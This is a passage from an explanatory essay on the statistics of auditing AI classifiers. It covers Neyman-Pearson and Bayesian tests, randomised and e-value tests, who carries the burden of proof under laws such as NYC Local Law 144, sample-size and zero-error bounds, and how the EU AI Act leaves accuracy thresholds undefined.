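The power is the probability of five successes under the alternative plus 0.44 times the probability of four, or 0.328 + 0.44 × 0.410 = 0.508.

Four successes can occur in five ways, depending on which trial failed, and each has a probability of 1/32 under the null hypothesis. The leftover allowance of 0.06875 is enough for 2.2 of them. Habiger and Rudra therefore reject the null hypothesis if the failure came in the first or last trial, reject it with probability 0.2 if the failure came in the third, and otherwise keep it. The size is still 0.1 and the power 0.508. This is valid under the lemma because all five sequences have the same likelihood ratio, and the best test may treat borderline results in any way that uses up the allowance.

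If the null hypothesis is true, the verdict of this test depends on a random draw in 1 out of 32 experiments, compared with 5 out of 32 for the ordinary randomised test. Habiger and Rudra call such a test minimally randomised. Without the draw, it becomes what they call minimally discrete and rejects in three of the 32 sequences. Its size is then 0.094 and its power 0.492, compared with 0.031 and 0.328 for the ordinary conservative test. They prove that, in general, the version without a draw stays within the significance level and never has less power than the conservative test it refines.

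The idea was developed mainly for procedures that combine many p-values, where small losses add up, but it would also work in a single audit of 100 cases. Each arrangement of nine errors adds so little to the false-alarm rate that the auditor could flag about 1.19 trillion of them and come extremely close to 0.05 without a random draw.

A short rule can do nearly as well as a written list of a trillion arrangements. For example, the auditor can pick five of the 100 places in the draw beforehand, say the last five. If there are nine errors, the auditor flags the classifier only if none of them fell in those five places. This happens in 62% of arrangements, so the test has a size of 0.0497 and a power of 0.629.

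An auditor would struggle to defend that verdict. Two classifiers with nine errors each would again get different verdicts, this time because one of them got the 97th case wrong, and the one with the extra error in the last five places would get the favorable verdict. If accuracy is constant, the number of errors is a sufficient statistic, so their positions provide no more information about accuracy than the lottery number does. The rule is still better than a lottery in one respect, because the audit record alone determines the verdict and repeating the calculation can't change it.

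The choice of ranking is also arbitrary, as Habiger and Rudra acknowledge. They use two different rankings in their own paper, and at α = 0.1 the two lead to different conclusions:

| Trial that failed | First ranking | Second ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First | Reject | Reject |
| Second | Keep | Reject |
| Third | Reject with probability 0.2 | Reject with probability 0.2 |
| Fourth | Keep | Keep |
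| Fifth | Reject | Keep |

Both rankings give a most powerful test, so someone who chose between them after seeing a failure in the second or fifth trial could get either verdict. The auditor therefore has to publish the ranking before the labels come in. The auditor also has to publish the order of the cases by then, because anyone who can rearrange them after learning which are wrong can decide the result.

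Habiger and Rudra suggest that prior knowledge of the subject could guide the ranking. In an audit, this could mean being stricter if the errors affect serious cases. A patient would understand that rule better than one about the 97th case, but it can break the false-alarm limit. Suppose 20% of cases are hard and the auditor flags a classifier with nine errors if at least two of them are on hard cases. If errors are equally likely on hard and easy cases, this flags 56% of classifiers with nine errors, and the size is 0.048. But if a reliable classifier has error rates of 15% on hard cases and 2.5% on easy ones, 60% of its errors are on hard cases. The rule then flags nearly every classifier with nine errors, and the size rises to 0.063. This can happen because the null hypothesis fixes only the overall accuracy, not how the errors are split between hard and easy cases.

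A ranking based on time avoids this problem. Suppose the auditor sorts the 100 cases by date and, if there are nine errors, flags the classifier when at least five of them are in the later half. If the accuracy has been 0.95 throughout, every arrangement of the nine errors is equally probable, and by symmetry exactly half of the arrangements lead to a flag. The size is 0.046. The power against a constant accuracy of 0.90 is 0.61, slightly below the randomised test's 0.63. But if the classifier degraded partway through the period, its errors will tend to come late, so a classifier with nine errors is more likely to be flagged. Habiger and Rudra similarly suggest that, for their five trials, one could rank first the sequences that cast doubt on the trials' independence. An auditor could explain to a vendor why late errors count for more, but could not give such a reason for a lottery number.

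## Does choosing a significance level bring the costs back in?

An auditor who flags a classifier at ten errors in 100 makes the same decisions as a Bayesian whose threshold η lies between 3.7 and 7.9. This threshold is the prior odds that the classifier is reliable, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm relative to a miss. A Bayesian can therefore object that the auditor has still made a judgement about priors and costs, but without having to state or defend it.

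### The ratio behind the limit

The judgement is about the product of the prior odds and the cost ratio, so a different belief about one implies a different belief about the other:

| If the prior reliability is | Flagging at ten errors minimises expected cost only if |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | A false alarm costs 3.7 to 7.9 times as much as a miss |
| 0.8 | A false alarm costs 0.9 to 2.0 times as much as a miss |
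| 0.95 | A miss costs 2.4 to 5.1 times as much as a false alarm |
| 0.99 | A miss costs 13 to 26 times as much as a false alarm |

An auditor who finds none of these rows believable should not use this test if the aim is to keep expected cost low. This applies even if the auditor took α = 0.05 from a contract or from convention, and so probably expressed no belief by using it, because patients and vendors bear the consequences of the trade-off whether or not anyone thought about it.

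### One limit, many ratios

The implied ratio also changes with the sample size. The table compares a test at the usual limit of 0.05 with a Bayesian test that keeps η at 4, the correct value for a prior of 0.8 and equal costs.

| Cases | Flags at (α = 0.05) | Implied η | Flags at (η = 4) | False-alarm rate (η = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 errors | 3.2 to 6.7 | 4 errors | 0.016 |
| 100 | 10 errors | 3.7 to 7.9 | 10 errors | 0.028 |
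| 200 | 16 errors | 1.5 to 3.1 | 17 errors | 0.024 |
| 500 | 34 errors | 0.09 to 0.20 | 39 errors | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 63 errors | 0.0004 to 0.0009 | 75 errors | 0.0004 |

The two auditors agree when the sample is small but differ widely with 1,000 cases, because 63 errors are 1,089 times more probable at an accuracy of 0.95 than at 0.90. If the prior is 0.5, flagging the classifier at 63 errors makes sense only for an auditor who thinks a miss is at least 1,089 times as costly as a false alarm. With 100 cases, the same auditor acted as though a false alarm were the costlier mistake, even though the cost of each mistake doesn't depend on how many cases are labelled.

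The inconsistency does harm, and showing this requires no choice of prior or costs. Suppose a regulator audits some classifiers with 100 cases and others with 1,000, and each group contains 1,000 reliable classifiers and 1,000 that have degraded to 0.90. With α = 0.05 throughout, the regulator flags a classifier at 10 errors in the smaller audits and 63 in the larger ones, which produces about 67 false alarms and 451 misses in total. With η = 3 throughout, the thresholds would be 9 and 74 errors, and both totals would be lower, at about 64 false alarms and 323 misses.

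The change would hurt the vendors in the 100-case group by raising their false-alarm rate from 0.028 to 0.063. A regulator who has promised every vendor a limit of 0.05 can't make that change. The fixed limit is therefore hard to defend as a way to reduce errors overall, though it is defensible as a promise to each vendor.

### Lindley's paradox

In 1957 the statistician Dennis Lindley described a more general version of the conflict. A result can be significant at a fixed level while a Bayesian analysis of the same data supports the null hypothesis, and the disagreement grows with the sample size.

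In the audit, an observed error rate of about 7.2% is equally probable whether the classifier's accuracy is 0.95 or 0.90, whatever the sample size. However, the cut-off for α = 0.05 falls towards 5% as the sample grows. It drops below 7.2% somewhere between 200 and 500 cases, and beyond that size some of the results that lead to a flag are more probable for a reliable classifier than for one with an accuracy of 0.90.

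How paradoxical this is depends on the alternative. For 63 errors in 1,000 cases:

| Alternative to an accuracy of exactly 0.95 | Which hypothesis makes the result more probable |
|---|---|
| Accuracy is 0.90 | Reliable, by 1,089 to 1 |
| Any accuracy from 0 to 0.95, all equally likely | Reliable, by 9.8 to 1 |
| Any accuracy from 0.90 to 0.95, all equally likely | Degraded, by 1.9 to 1 |
| Accuracy is 0.94 | Degraded, by 4.8 to 1 |

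The second row is closest to Lindley's own case. With that alternative, a result that barely leads to a flag favours "reliable" by 1.6 to 1 in a sample of 100, 9.8 to 1 in a sample of 1,000 and more than 140 to 1 in a sample of 100,000, although the p-value is below 0.05 each time. The alternative does badly because it includes many values that the data rule out, as the flat prior did in the financial audit.

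The Neyman-Pearson auditor can reply using the last two rows. A ratio of 1,089 to 1 shows that the accuracy isn't 0.90, but the accuracy may still have fallen below 0.95. The classifier got 93.7% of the cases right, which a small decline explains better than no decline. Since the test is the most powerful against every accuracy below 0.95, an auditor who wants to detect any decline can reasonably flag the classifier at 63 errors.

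An auditor who chose 0.90 because smaller drops don't matter can't give that reply. Keeping α at 0.05 in a large sample would waste the extra labels on shrinking a miss rate that is already tiny. The auditor can avoid this by reducing α as the sample grows. With 1,000 cases and α = 0.001, the auditor would flag a classifier at 74 or more errors and still catch 99.8% of those that have degraded to 0.90.

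### What a limit offers people who disagree

The vendor and the regulator who earlier disagreed about η wanted thresholds of 38 and 1. If they settle on α = 0.05 for 100 cases, the implied η is 3.7 to 7.9, which matches neither threshold. They would have reached it by bargaining, so it would be a mistake to read it as anyone's hidden belief.

Both can also check the false-alarm rate of 0.028, which doesn't depend on the prior. Anyone who knows a Bayesian rule's critical value can calculate its false-alarm rate too, but nothing in the Bayesian method keeps that rate low. One of the Bayesian auditors described earlier, who thought a miss ten times as costly as a false alarm, flagged 56% of reliable classifiers. Chugg, Lardy and colleagues (2025), in *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing*, call the lack of a prior-free guarantee on false alarms the "hefty price" of the Bayesian approach.

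They also show that the best rule for a Bayesian who accepts such a limit is still a Bayesian one, but with the cost of a false alarm multiplied by (π0 + λ) / π0, where λ is large enough to keep the test within the limit. An auditor with a prior of 0.5 and equal costs would normally flag at eight errors, with a false-alarm rate of 0.128. To stay within 0.05, that auditor has to treat false alarms as 3.7 times as costly as they are, which makes λ about 1.4. The limit has no effect on an auditor whose own η is already above 3.7.

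Mayo (2025) defends error rates on philosophical grounds in *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?*. Mayo argues that a claim is unwarranted if little has been done to find its flaws, and that critics of AI systems already reason this way. For example, they criticise "fairness hacking", in which a developer tries different sensitive attributes or fairness measures until one gives the desired answer. They object that this method would easily have produced a favourable result even for an unfair system. Their objection concerns how the method performs over many uses, which a likelihood ratio calculated from the chosen result alone doesn't reflect.

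A vendor could commission three audits, each on a separate sample of 100 cases, and publish only the one with the fewest errors. A classifier that has degraded to 0.90 passes a single audit 45% of the time, but passes at least one of three 83% of the time. A Bayesian who knows about the other two audits can and should include the selection in the calculation of Λ. A Bayesian who sees only the published result would be misled, and so would a Neyman-Pearson auditor. Mayo's remedies, registering the plan in advance and adjusting the error rates for selection, require someone to know how many audits there were.

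### Can a test show that a classifier is reliable?

Some financial auditors instead complain that a conventional test can't produce the kind of evidence an audit needs. Derks, de Swart and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Approach to Audit Evidence*, point out that auditing standards define evidence as information that can support or contradict the claims in a company's accounts. A p-value measures only how badly the data fit the null hypothesis, so a high one doesn't count as support for that hypothesis.

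In their main example, an auditor wants to know whether at most 3% of a company's purchase orders carry an incorrect signature. The auditor checks 99 orders and finds no errors. The p-value is 1, so the only formal conclusion is that the auditor can't reject the null hypothesis. The Bayesian analysis starts from a prior that is based on the auditor's assessment of the company's controls and has the same weight as 33 correct orders. The sample raises the probability that the error rate is at most 3% from 64.5% to 98.3%, and the Bayes factor in favour of that claim is about 31.

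The complaint also applies to the classifier audit. A classifier that makes nine errors in 100 passes, although that result is 3.7 times as probable for a degraded classifier as for a reliable one. A vendor who advertised the pass as proof of reliability would be misusing it.

Still, a Neyman-Pearson test has a power, so its result tells the auditor more about the alternative than a bare p-value does. If the auditor reports only "pass", the odds that the classifier has degraded to an accuracy of 0.90 fall by a little over half, since 45% of degraded classifiers pass and 97% of reliable ones do. With 1,000 cases and a critical value of 74, a pass would be very strong evidence against an accuracy of 0.90. Derks and colleagues calculate that if 4% of the purchase orders were wrong, their conventional test would fail to detect it 90% of the time, which is why not rejecting the null hypothesis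 means so little there.

The Bayes factor also has a weakness, as another of their examples shows. Using fictional data on 10,000 customers, they test whether a bank's algorithm wrongly marks paying customers as likely defaulters at the same rate in four ethnic groups. The rates range from about 9% to 11%. The p-value is 0.37, while the Bayes factor in favour of equal rates is 11,078, which they describe as extreme evidence.

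Much of that number comes from the alternative hypothesis, which lets the groups' rates differ by any amount. Data with small differences are very unlikely under it, as in Lindley's paradox. If the alternative instead had the groups' rates scattered around a common average with a standard deviation of two percentage points, a rough calculation suggests the same data would favour equal rates by only about 7 to 1. A bank that quoted the larger figure would overstate its evidence against differences of the size people are likely to worry about. Derks and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayes factor is sensitive to the prior, that no default prior exists for audit sampling, and that a conventional test can be preferable when a prior is difficult or expensive to justify.

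### Tests that need only some of the inputs

Between the two tests lie several methods for auditors who know something about the prior or the costs, but not everything:

| Method | What the auditor supplies, besides the sample |
|---|---|
| Bayesian test | Prior reliability, error costs, both accuracies |
| Weighted sum of error rates | One weight, both accuracies |
| Minimax test | Error costs, both accuracies |
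| Conservative Bayesian inference | Part of a prior, the accuracy to be demonstrated, the confidence required |
| Neyman-Pearson test | Certified accuracy, α |

The auditor can minimise a weighted sum of the false-alarm and miss rates, after deciding how much worse a 1% false-alarm rate is than a 1% miss rate. This weight replaces η as the threshold for Λ, so the best test flags the classifier when Λ exceeds the weight. With equal weights, the auditor flags at 8 or more errors in 100 and at 73 or more in 1,000, and the false-alarm rate falls from 0.128 to 0.001. This removes the conflict between sample sizes, but it doesn't help a vendor and a regulator who disagree, since they would now argue about the weight.

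**Minimax tests.** An auditor who can state the costs but not the prior can prepare for the least favourable prior. The expected cost of a test is at its highest when every classifier is reliable or when every classifier is degraded, so the auditor minimises the larger of C10 × size and C01 × (1 − power), taking correct verdicts to cost nothing. With equal costs:

| Flags at | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Larger of the two |
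|---|---|---|---|
| 7 errors | 0.234 | 0.117 | 0.234 |
| 8 errors | 0.128 | 0.206 | 0.206 |
| 9 errors | 0.063 | 0.321 | 0.321 |

Without randomisation, the best threshold is eight errors. An auditor willing to randomise could also flag 40% of the classifiers with seven errors, which makes both rates 0.17. A Bayesian with equal costs could use the same test at a prior of 0.46, the prior at which the lowest achievable expected cost is highest.

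A minimax auditor would choose the conventional critical value of ten errors only if they considered a false alarm about 7 to 20 times as costly as a miss. The drawback of the minimax method is that the worst-case prior it guards against may be far from the real one. If 95% of classifiers are reliable, guarding against a prior of 0.46 leads to many unnecessary false alarms.

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the parts of a prior that the evidence justifies, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below this target". Many complete priors fit such a statement, and the assessor reports the lowest confidence that any of them would give after taking the data into account.

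Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, apply this to a safety monitor in a self-driving car. The monitor is a classifier that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes, so it can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing something dangerous. The least favourable prior turns out to have just two points. It places the assessor's confidence, a, at the acceptable failure rates that make the observed data least probable (likelihood L2), and the remaining 1 − a at the unacceptable rates that make them most probable (L1). The lowest possible confidence is then

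a L2 / [a L2 + (1 − a) L1]

In their scenarios, the assessor is 90% confident beforehand that the monitor fails at most about once in nine billion decisions, and needs 95% confidence in some upper bound on the failure rate. These targets are illustrative and don't come from a safety standard. They compare four versions of the analysis, which differ in whether the log records each failure's type and whether the assessor sets a minimum for the total failure rate or for each type separately.

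All four versions require the same number of decisions if there are no failures, but their results differ after a single failure. Suppose a monitor fails after roughly 900 billion correct decisions. When the log records failure types and the assessor has set a minimum for each, the monitor needs about 10 trillion further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, around a thousand times as many as when the log doesn't record types. When the log records types but the assessor has set only a minimum total, one failure is enough to reduce confidence to zero permanently, because the assessor's beliefs allow that a good monitor makes only errors of the other type.

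An assessor who ignores failure types can therefore believe the analysis is cautious when it is much too optimistic. For incomplete logs, Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the confidence for every possible split of the failures between the two types and using the lowest.

The method can also be too severe to be useful. In the audit of 100 cases, suppose an auditor is 80% confident that a classifier's accuracy is at least 0.95, finds five errors, and asks how confident to be that the accuracy is at least 0.90. If the auditor can justify saying that no such classifier has an error rate below 3%, the formula gives a lowest possible confidence of 92%. If the auditor can only rule out error rates below 0.1%, the lowest possible confidence is less than one in 100,000. A classifier with accuracy 0.95 makes five errors in 100 cases on average, but the least favourable prior places the auditor's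 80% confidence on an accuracy of 0.999. The auditor does not have to specify a full prior, but the result depends on which very low error rates the auditor can rule out, a detail few auditors would have thought to consider.

### Choosing the level after seeing the data

Under the ordinary rules, the auditor reports the same result for twelve errors as for ten, a flag with a false-alarm limit of 0.05. Twelve errors have a p-value of 0.004, but according to *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), the auditor can't validly use that to report a flag at the 0.005 level instead. Even a p-value of 0.0001 doesn't justify claiming a rejection at 0.05 unless somebody fixed that level before seeing the data.

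Chugg and colleagues develop tests that allow the level to be chosen after seeing the data, and these tests make the costs explicit. In one natural version, a false alarm at level α costs 1/α, which is 20 at the 0.05 level and 200 at the 0.005 level. The average cost for a reliable classifier must not exceed 1, however the level is chosen. If the level is fixed at 0.05, this means that 20 times the false-alarm probability must be at most 1, which is the ordinary false-alarm limit. They prove that the best test in that case is the one given by the Neyman-Pearson lemma.

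With two levels to choose from, the tempting practice breaks the condition. The auditor claims the 0.005 level at twelve or more errors and the 0.05 level at ten or eleven, and the average cost is

200 × 0.0043 + 20 × 0.0239 = 1.33

A valid method uses an e-value, a non-negative number calculated from the data whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The likelihood ratio Λ is an e-value because its average for a reliable classifier is exactly 1. The auditor may choose the significance level at any time, including after seeing the data, and flag the classifier if that level is at least 1/Λ. Twelve errors give a Λ of 35, which justifies a level of 0.028, and fourteen give a Λ of 157, which justifies 0.006.

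This freedom reduces the test's power. To flag a classifier at the 0.05 level, the auditor needs a Λ of at least 20, which takes twelve errors instead of ten. The test then detects 30% of classifiers whose accuracy has fallen to 0.90, compared with 55% for the conventional test.

An auditor can keep the conventional test's power and handle nine errors in a new way by using a different e-value. *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value* (2023) recovers the Neyman-Pearson lemma by replacing the random draw with a rejection at a larger level. The auditor would flag the classifier at the 0.05 level for ten or more errors and at the 0.08 level for nine. The average cost is 20 × 0.0282 + 12.5 × 0.0349, which is 1. Two vendors with nine errors each would get the same verdict, and both would know the evidence was weaker than the usual standard. Somebody would still have to decide whether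 a flag at 0.08 is enough to withdraw a classifier.

Chugg and colleagues fully describe the best non-randomised tests only for continuous measurements, and they say that discrete data such as error counts are much harder to treat. Their guarantee also differs from the one in an ordinary audit contract. It limits the average loss from false alarms, counting those at stricter levels more heavily, but not how often false alarms happen at whichever level the auditor ends up reporting. They defend this as a return to decision theory, which has always judged rules by their expected loss. A vendor who wants to know how many sound classifiers the auditor will flag might still prefer the ordinary guarantee.

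## Which claim should be presumed true, and how many labelled cases are enough?

So far the null hypothesis has been "the classifier is reliable", so the significance level protects vendors by limiting how often a reliable classifier fails. It does not protect the people whose cases a degraded classifier gets wrong. With 100 labelled cases, 45% of classifiers that have fallen to 0.90 still pass. The auditor can protect these people instead by swapping the hypotheses, or protect both groups by paying for more labels.

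### Who carries the burden of proof

The null hypothesis, which Cen and Alur compare to a legal presumption, affects how much evidence a company will want to supply. If the auditor presumes compliance, a company that supplies very little data is fairly safe, because a small sample rarely overturns a presumption. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, the company needs data to clear itself, so it has a reason to supply plenty.

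The incentive is strong in the running example. Both tests below have a significance level of 0.05, but the null hypothesis is that the classifier is reliable in the first test and that its accuracy is 0.90 or less in the second.

| Cases supplied | Degraded classifier (0.90) escapes a flag under the first test | Reliable classifier (0.95) passes the second test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92% | 0% |
| 29 | 84% | 23% |
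| 100 | 45% | 44% |
| 239 | 12% | 91% |

A vendor trying to hide a classifier's faults would supply only five cases if the audit presumed the classifier reliable. If the audit instead presumes it unreliable, no classifier can pass with fewer than 29 cases, however good it is.

Cen and Alur's example is New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023. It bars employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The auditor must report how often the tool selects candidates of each sex and race. The city's rules require the audit to use enough historical data to be "statistically significant", but do not specify a null hypothesis.

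If the null hypothesis is that the tool complies, employers gain by releasing as little data as they can, and the law does not fix the period the data must cover. The rules also forbid auditors to infer a candidate's missing race or sex, so a large set of records may contain few usable ones. Cen and Alur find a second problem in the instruction to collect data until the result is significant. A test can't confirm its null hypothesis, so if the tool does comply, an auditor who followed the instruction literally would keep going until a false alarm turned up. The instruction makes sense if the null hypothesis is instead that the tool does not comply, because the employer then has to supply enough data to show that any bias is small.

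### The audit with the presumption reversed

Suppose the auditor of 100 cases presumes that accuracy is 0.90 or less and certifies the classifier only if the test rejects this presumption. A classifier with an accuracy of exactly 0.90 makes four errors or fewer 2.4% of the time and five or fewer 5.8% of the time. Less accurate classifiers make so few errors less often. The auditor therefore certifies at four errors or fewer, and α now caps the probability of certifying a classifier whose accuracy is 0.90 or less.

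The drawback is that sound classifiers often fail. A classifier with a true accuracy of 0.95 makes five errors on average and is certified only 44% of the time. For a 95% chance of certification, it would need a true accuracy of about 0.98.

The auditor can run both tests on the same 100 cases. Accuracy can't be at least 0.95 and at most 0.90 at once, so no more than one of the two null hypotheses is true, and the chance of wrongly rejecting a true one stays within 5%. Three verdicts are then possible:

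| True accuracy | Certified (0 to 4 errors) | Neither (5 to 9 errors) | Flagged (10 or more errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.949 | 0.051 | below 0.001 |
| 0.95 | 0.436 | 0.536 | 0.028 |
| 0.93 | 0.163 | 0.675 | 0.162 |
| 0.90 | 0.024 | 0.428 | 0.549 |

More than half of audits of reliable classifiers and 43% of audits of degraded ones end in the middle column. An auditor who ran only the first test would report all of these as passes, even when the classifier had degraded and 100 cases were too few to show it.

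In *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening*, Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026) avoid this ambiguity in a different setting. Their procedure screens for AI-written text and caps the rate of false alerts on human documents. When a document raises no alert, they report insufficient evidence and do not certify a human author.

The reversed test needs the required accuracy to be lower than the classifier's actual accuracy. If an auditor presumed that accuracy was below 0.95 and made the vendor prove otherwise, a classifier tested on 100 cases would pass only with one error or none. A classifier with exactly the promised accuracy of 0.95 would pass 4% of the time, and more labels could not raise that rate above α. A certification test therefore has to tolerate some shortfall, here the five points between 0.95 and 0.90.

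A cancer registry in British Columbia uses this kind of presumption to audit language models that decide which pathology reports describe a tumour it must record. *A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting* (Gondara, Simkin and Devji, 2024) borrows the design from trials that try to show that two treatments work equally well. The null hypothesis is that the models' performance differs from that of human experts by at least two percentage points. The experts classify a random sample of reports without knowing the models' decisions, and the registry concludes that the models are close enough only if it can reject that hypothesis.

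The fairer presumption depends partly on whether the classifier is already certified and in use. If a classifier is refused before anyone uses it, the vendor loses a sale and patients' care doesn't change, which is a good reason to make the vendor prove that it works. Once a hospital relies on a certified classifier, withdrawing it on weak evidence also disrupts care, and the certificate is some evidence in its favour. But the certificate is only as reliable as the audit behind it. If that audit used a test that presumed reliability and had little power, nobody has ever had to show that the classifier works.

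### Choosing the number of cases

For any fixed false-alarm probability, α, a larger sample reduces the miss probability, β, so the auditor can choose a sample size, n, that keeps both within agreed limits. Suppose the vendor accepts an α of 0.05 and the regulator wants a power of 0.90 (β = 0.10) if the classifier's true accuracy is 0.90.

The normal approximation gives a formula. Let c be the cut-off for the number of errors, and let z_α be the number of standard deviations above its mean that a normal variable exceeds with probability α. This is 1.645 for 0.05 and 1.282 for 0.10. To keep false alarms at α, the cut-off must lie z_α standard deviations above the mean for a reliable classifier:

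c = n(1 − p0) + z_α √(n p0(1 − p0))

To keep misses at β, it must also lie z_β standard deviations below the mean for a degraded one:

c = n(1 − p1) − z_β √(n p1(1 − p1))

Setting the two equal and dividing by √n leaves

√n (p0 − p1) = z_α √(p0(1 − p0)) + z_β √(p1(1 − p1))

and therefore

n = [(z_α √(p0(1 − p0)) + z_β √(p1(1 − p1))) / (p0 − p1)]²

With accuracies of 0.95 and 0.90, the fraction is (1.645 × 0.218 + 1.282 × 0.300) / 0.05 = 14.86, and its square is 220.8, so the auditor needs about 221 labelled cases.

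Ham and colleagues describe how to find the exact number of labelled cases needed. The auditor builds the randomised Neyman-Pearson test for one case, then for two, and so on, stopping at the first sample size where the miss probability is low enough. No other test can do better at the smaller sizes, so none can meet both error limits with fewer cases. This audit needs 230 cases.

An auditor who does not randomise needs 233 cases to reach a power of 0.90, and flags the classifier at 18 or more errors. With the 221 cases given by the formula, the critical value is also 18, but the power is only 0.85. Power rises and falls in a sawtooth pattern as cases are added, and it drops below 0.90 again at some sizes up to 255. It stays at or above 0.90 from 256 cases onward, so 256 is the safer budget.

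The certification test needs slightly more cases. To cap the probability of wrongful certification at 0.05 and still certify 90% of classifiers with an accuracy of 0.95, the auditor needs 239 cases and certifies at 16 errors or fewer. At 298 cases the middle column disappears, because the first test flags at 22 errors or more and the second certifies at 21 or fewer. The probabilities of wrongful flagging and wrongful certification are then both below 5%.

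In still larger samples, a classifier can fail the first test and pass the second, as it would with 70 errors in 1,000 cases. The two results are consistent, because its accuracy is almost certainly between 0.90 and 0.95. The contract has to specify what happens in that case.

The size of the drop matters far more than the error limits, because the formula divides by its square:

| Accuracy the audit should detect | Approximate number of cases (α = 0.05, power 0.90) |
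|---|---|
| 0.85 | 67 |
| 0.90 | 221 |
| 0.93 | 1,175 |
| 0.94 | 4,394 |

This is why the cancer registry's audit is so much larger than the running example. Gondara and colleagues assume an expert accuracy of 98%, a margin of two percentage points, a significance level of 0.05 and a power of 97.5%, for which their formula gives a sample size of 1,506 reports. A five-point margin would reduce this to 241. The formula comes from trials that compare two separate groups of patients, whereas here the experts and the models read the same reports. Paired readings usually differ with less random variation than readings of different reports, so 1,506 is probably more than the registry needs.

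### When the audit finds no errors

A vendor may want to show that errors are very rare, and for that purpose the best possible audit is one without any. Suppose the highest tolerable error rate is ε. A classifier with that error rate gets n independent cases right with probability (1 − ε)^n, and a worse one does so less often. If the auditor certifies only after n flawless cases, the probability of wrongful certification is therefore at most δ once

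(1 − ε)^n ≤ δ, or n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

Mandap and colleagues calculate that a false-alert rate of 0.001 at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) requires 2,995 documents. For small ε, the requirement is close to 3/ε, which gives a quick check on any claim of near-perfection. A vendor who reports 300 cases without an error has excluded only error rates above about 1%.

Like a p-value, the 95% is not the probability that a claim about this particular classifier is true. The bound assumes that the auditor fixed n in advance and didn't use the results to decide when to stop.

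The test often fails vendors whose classifiers meet the limit. A classifier with an error rate of 0.0005, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 cases without an error. To have a 90% chance, it would need an error rate of about 0.000035. The auditor could agree beforehand to tolerate one error, which would raise the required sample to about 4,740 cases.

Some certification schemes use a much looser calculation based on Hoeffding's inequality. The average of n independent scores between 0 and 1 falls more than t below its expected value with probability at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for t gives a margin of √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), which the auditor adds to the observed error rate. If the audit finds no errors, the auditor needs a margin of 0.001 to exclude an error rate of 0.001. This takes about 1.5 million cases, 500 times as many as the exact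 bound requires.

Hoeffding's inequality is wasteful here because it allows for scores of any spread, including a classifier that is wrong half the time. Rare errors vary much less. The waste is smaller but still large in the ordinary audit. Mandap and colleagues give a sample-size rule based on the inequality, with the cut-off halfway between the two expected error rates:

n ≥ (2 / Δ²) × the larger of ln(1/α) and ln(1/β)

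For a drop of Δ = 0.05 with the same error limits as before, the inequality requires 2,397 cases, while the exact test requires 233. The inequality is useful when scores aren't simply right or wrong and their distribution is unknown, but an auditor who counts errors knows that the distribution is binomial.

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a Hoeffding-based certificate for AI systems and illustrates it with a car's emergency braking. Levy and Perl use aviation's target of one failure per billion hours. Their method makes small random changes to each test image, fits a normal curve to the network's confidence in the leading wrong answer, and calculates the probability of failure from the tail of that curve. It then averages these probabilities over many images and adds a Hoeffding margin. Getting that margin below one in a billion at 99% confidence would take about 2.3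 billion billion images. Even the exact zero-error bound would take 4.6 billion cases without an error.

They acknowledge that Hoeffding bounds are very conservative and could force developers to abandon models that are safe enough. The fitted curve can give a tiny estimate of the failure rate from a modest sample, but only by assuming the shape of a tail that contains almost no data. They also concede that the formal guarantee fails when the scores aren't normal. Counting errors can't certify a failure rate of one in a billion with any realistic number of labels.

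### Who decides what accuracy is enough

The calculations take p0 and p1 as given, and in the European Union it is mostly the provider who chooses them. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, but it sets no number. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, found no adopted standard, guideline or court decision that explains what "appropriate" means. They expect the European standards now in preparation to cover procedure and leave the hard choices to providers, most of whom may assess their own compliance.

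A provider's choice of p0 affects how likely an audit is to detect a drop in accuracy. If the vendor in the running example certified an accuracy of 0.93 instead of 0.95, the auditor of 100 cases would flag at twelve errors instead of ten, and the chance of catching a fall to 0.90 would drop from 55% to 30%. Having to advertise a lower accuracy would deter the vendor somewhat, but only if buyers compare the figures.

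Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues use melanoma detection to show why no single performance threshold would suit every case. If a system replaces yearly check-ups by a dermatologist, it should be at least as good as the dermatologist. A lower standard may be enough if the system only supplements visits to a general practitioner. Even a comparison with humans leaves open whether the system has to match the average doctor or the best one.

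Overall accuracy can also be the wrong thing to certify. One app for detecting melanoma was advertised as 99.8% accurate, but melanoma is so rare in the general population that a system that never reported one could score about as well. An audit should therefore test the error rate among actual melanomas separately, which changes the sample size needed. If one mole in 200 were a melanoma, an auditor would have to draw about 20,000 random moles to find 100 melanomas. Sampling from confirmed cases would take less work, provided that they resemble the cases the system will be used on.

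Levy and Perl would take the decision away from providers and have a public authority set the acceptable failure rate, openly and with reasons, before anyone tests the system. They compare this to setting a speed limit, which means accepting a certain number of accidents in return for mobility. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that uniform thresholds can't work across so many different uses, but an authority could set a separate figure for each use. It would also have to set p1, which affects the cost of labelling. An audit designed to catch a fall from 0.95 to 0.94 needs more than 4,000 labels.

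### Cheaper labels

One way to pay less is to let another AI system label most of the cases and have people check some of them. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how many human labels this saves. The AI judge rates all N cases, people label a random n of them, and the analysis uses the human labels to correct the AI's average. If an audit with human labels alone would need n* cases, the mixed audit reaches the same precision with

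n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

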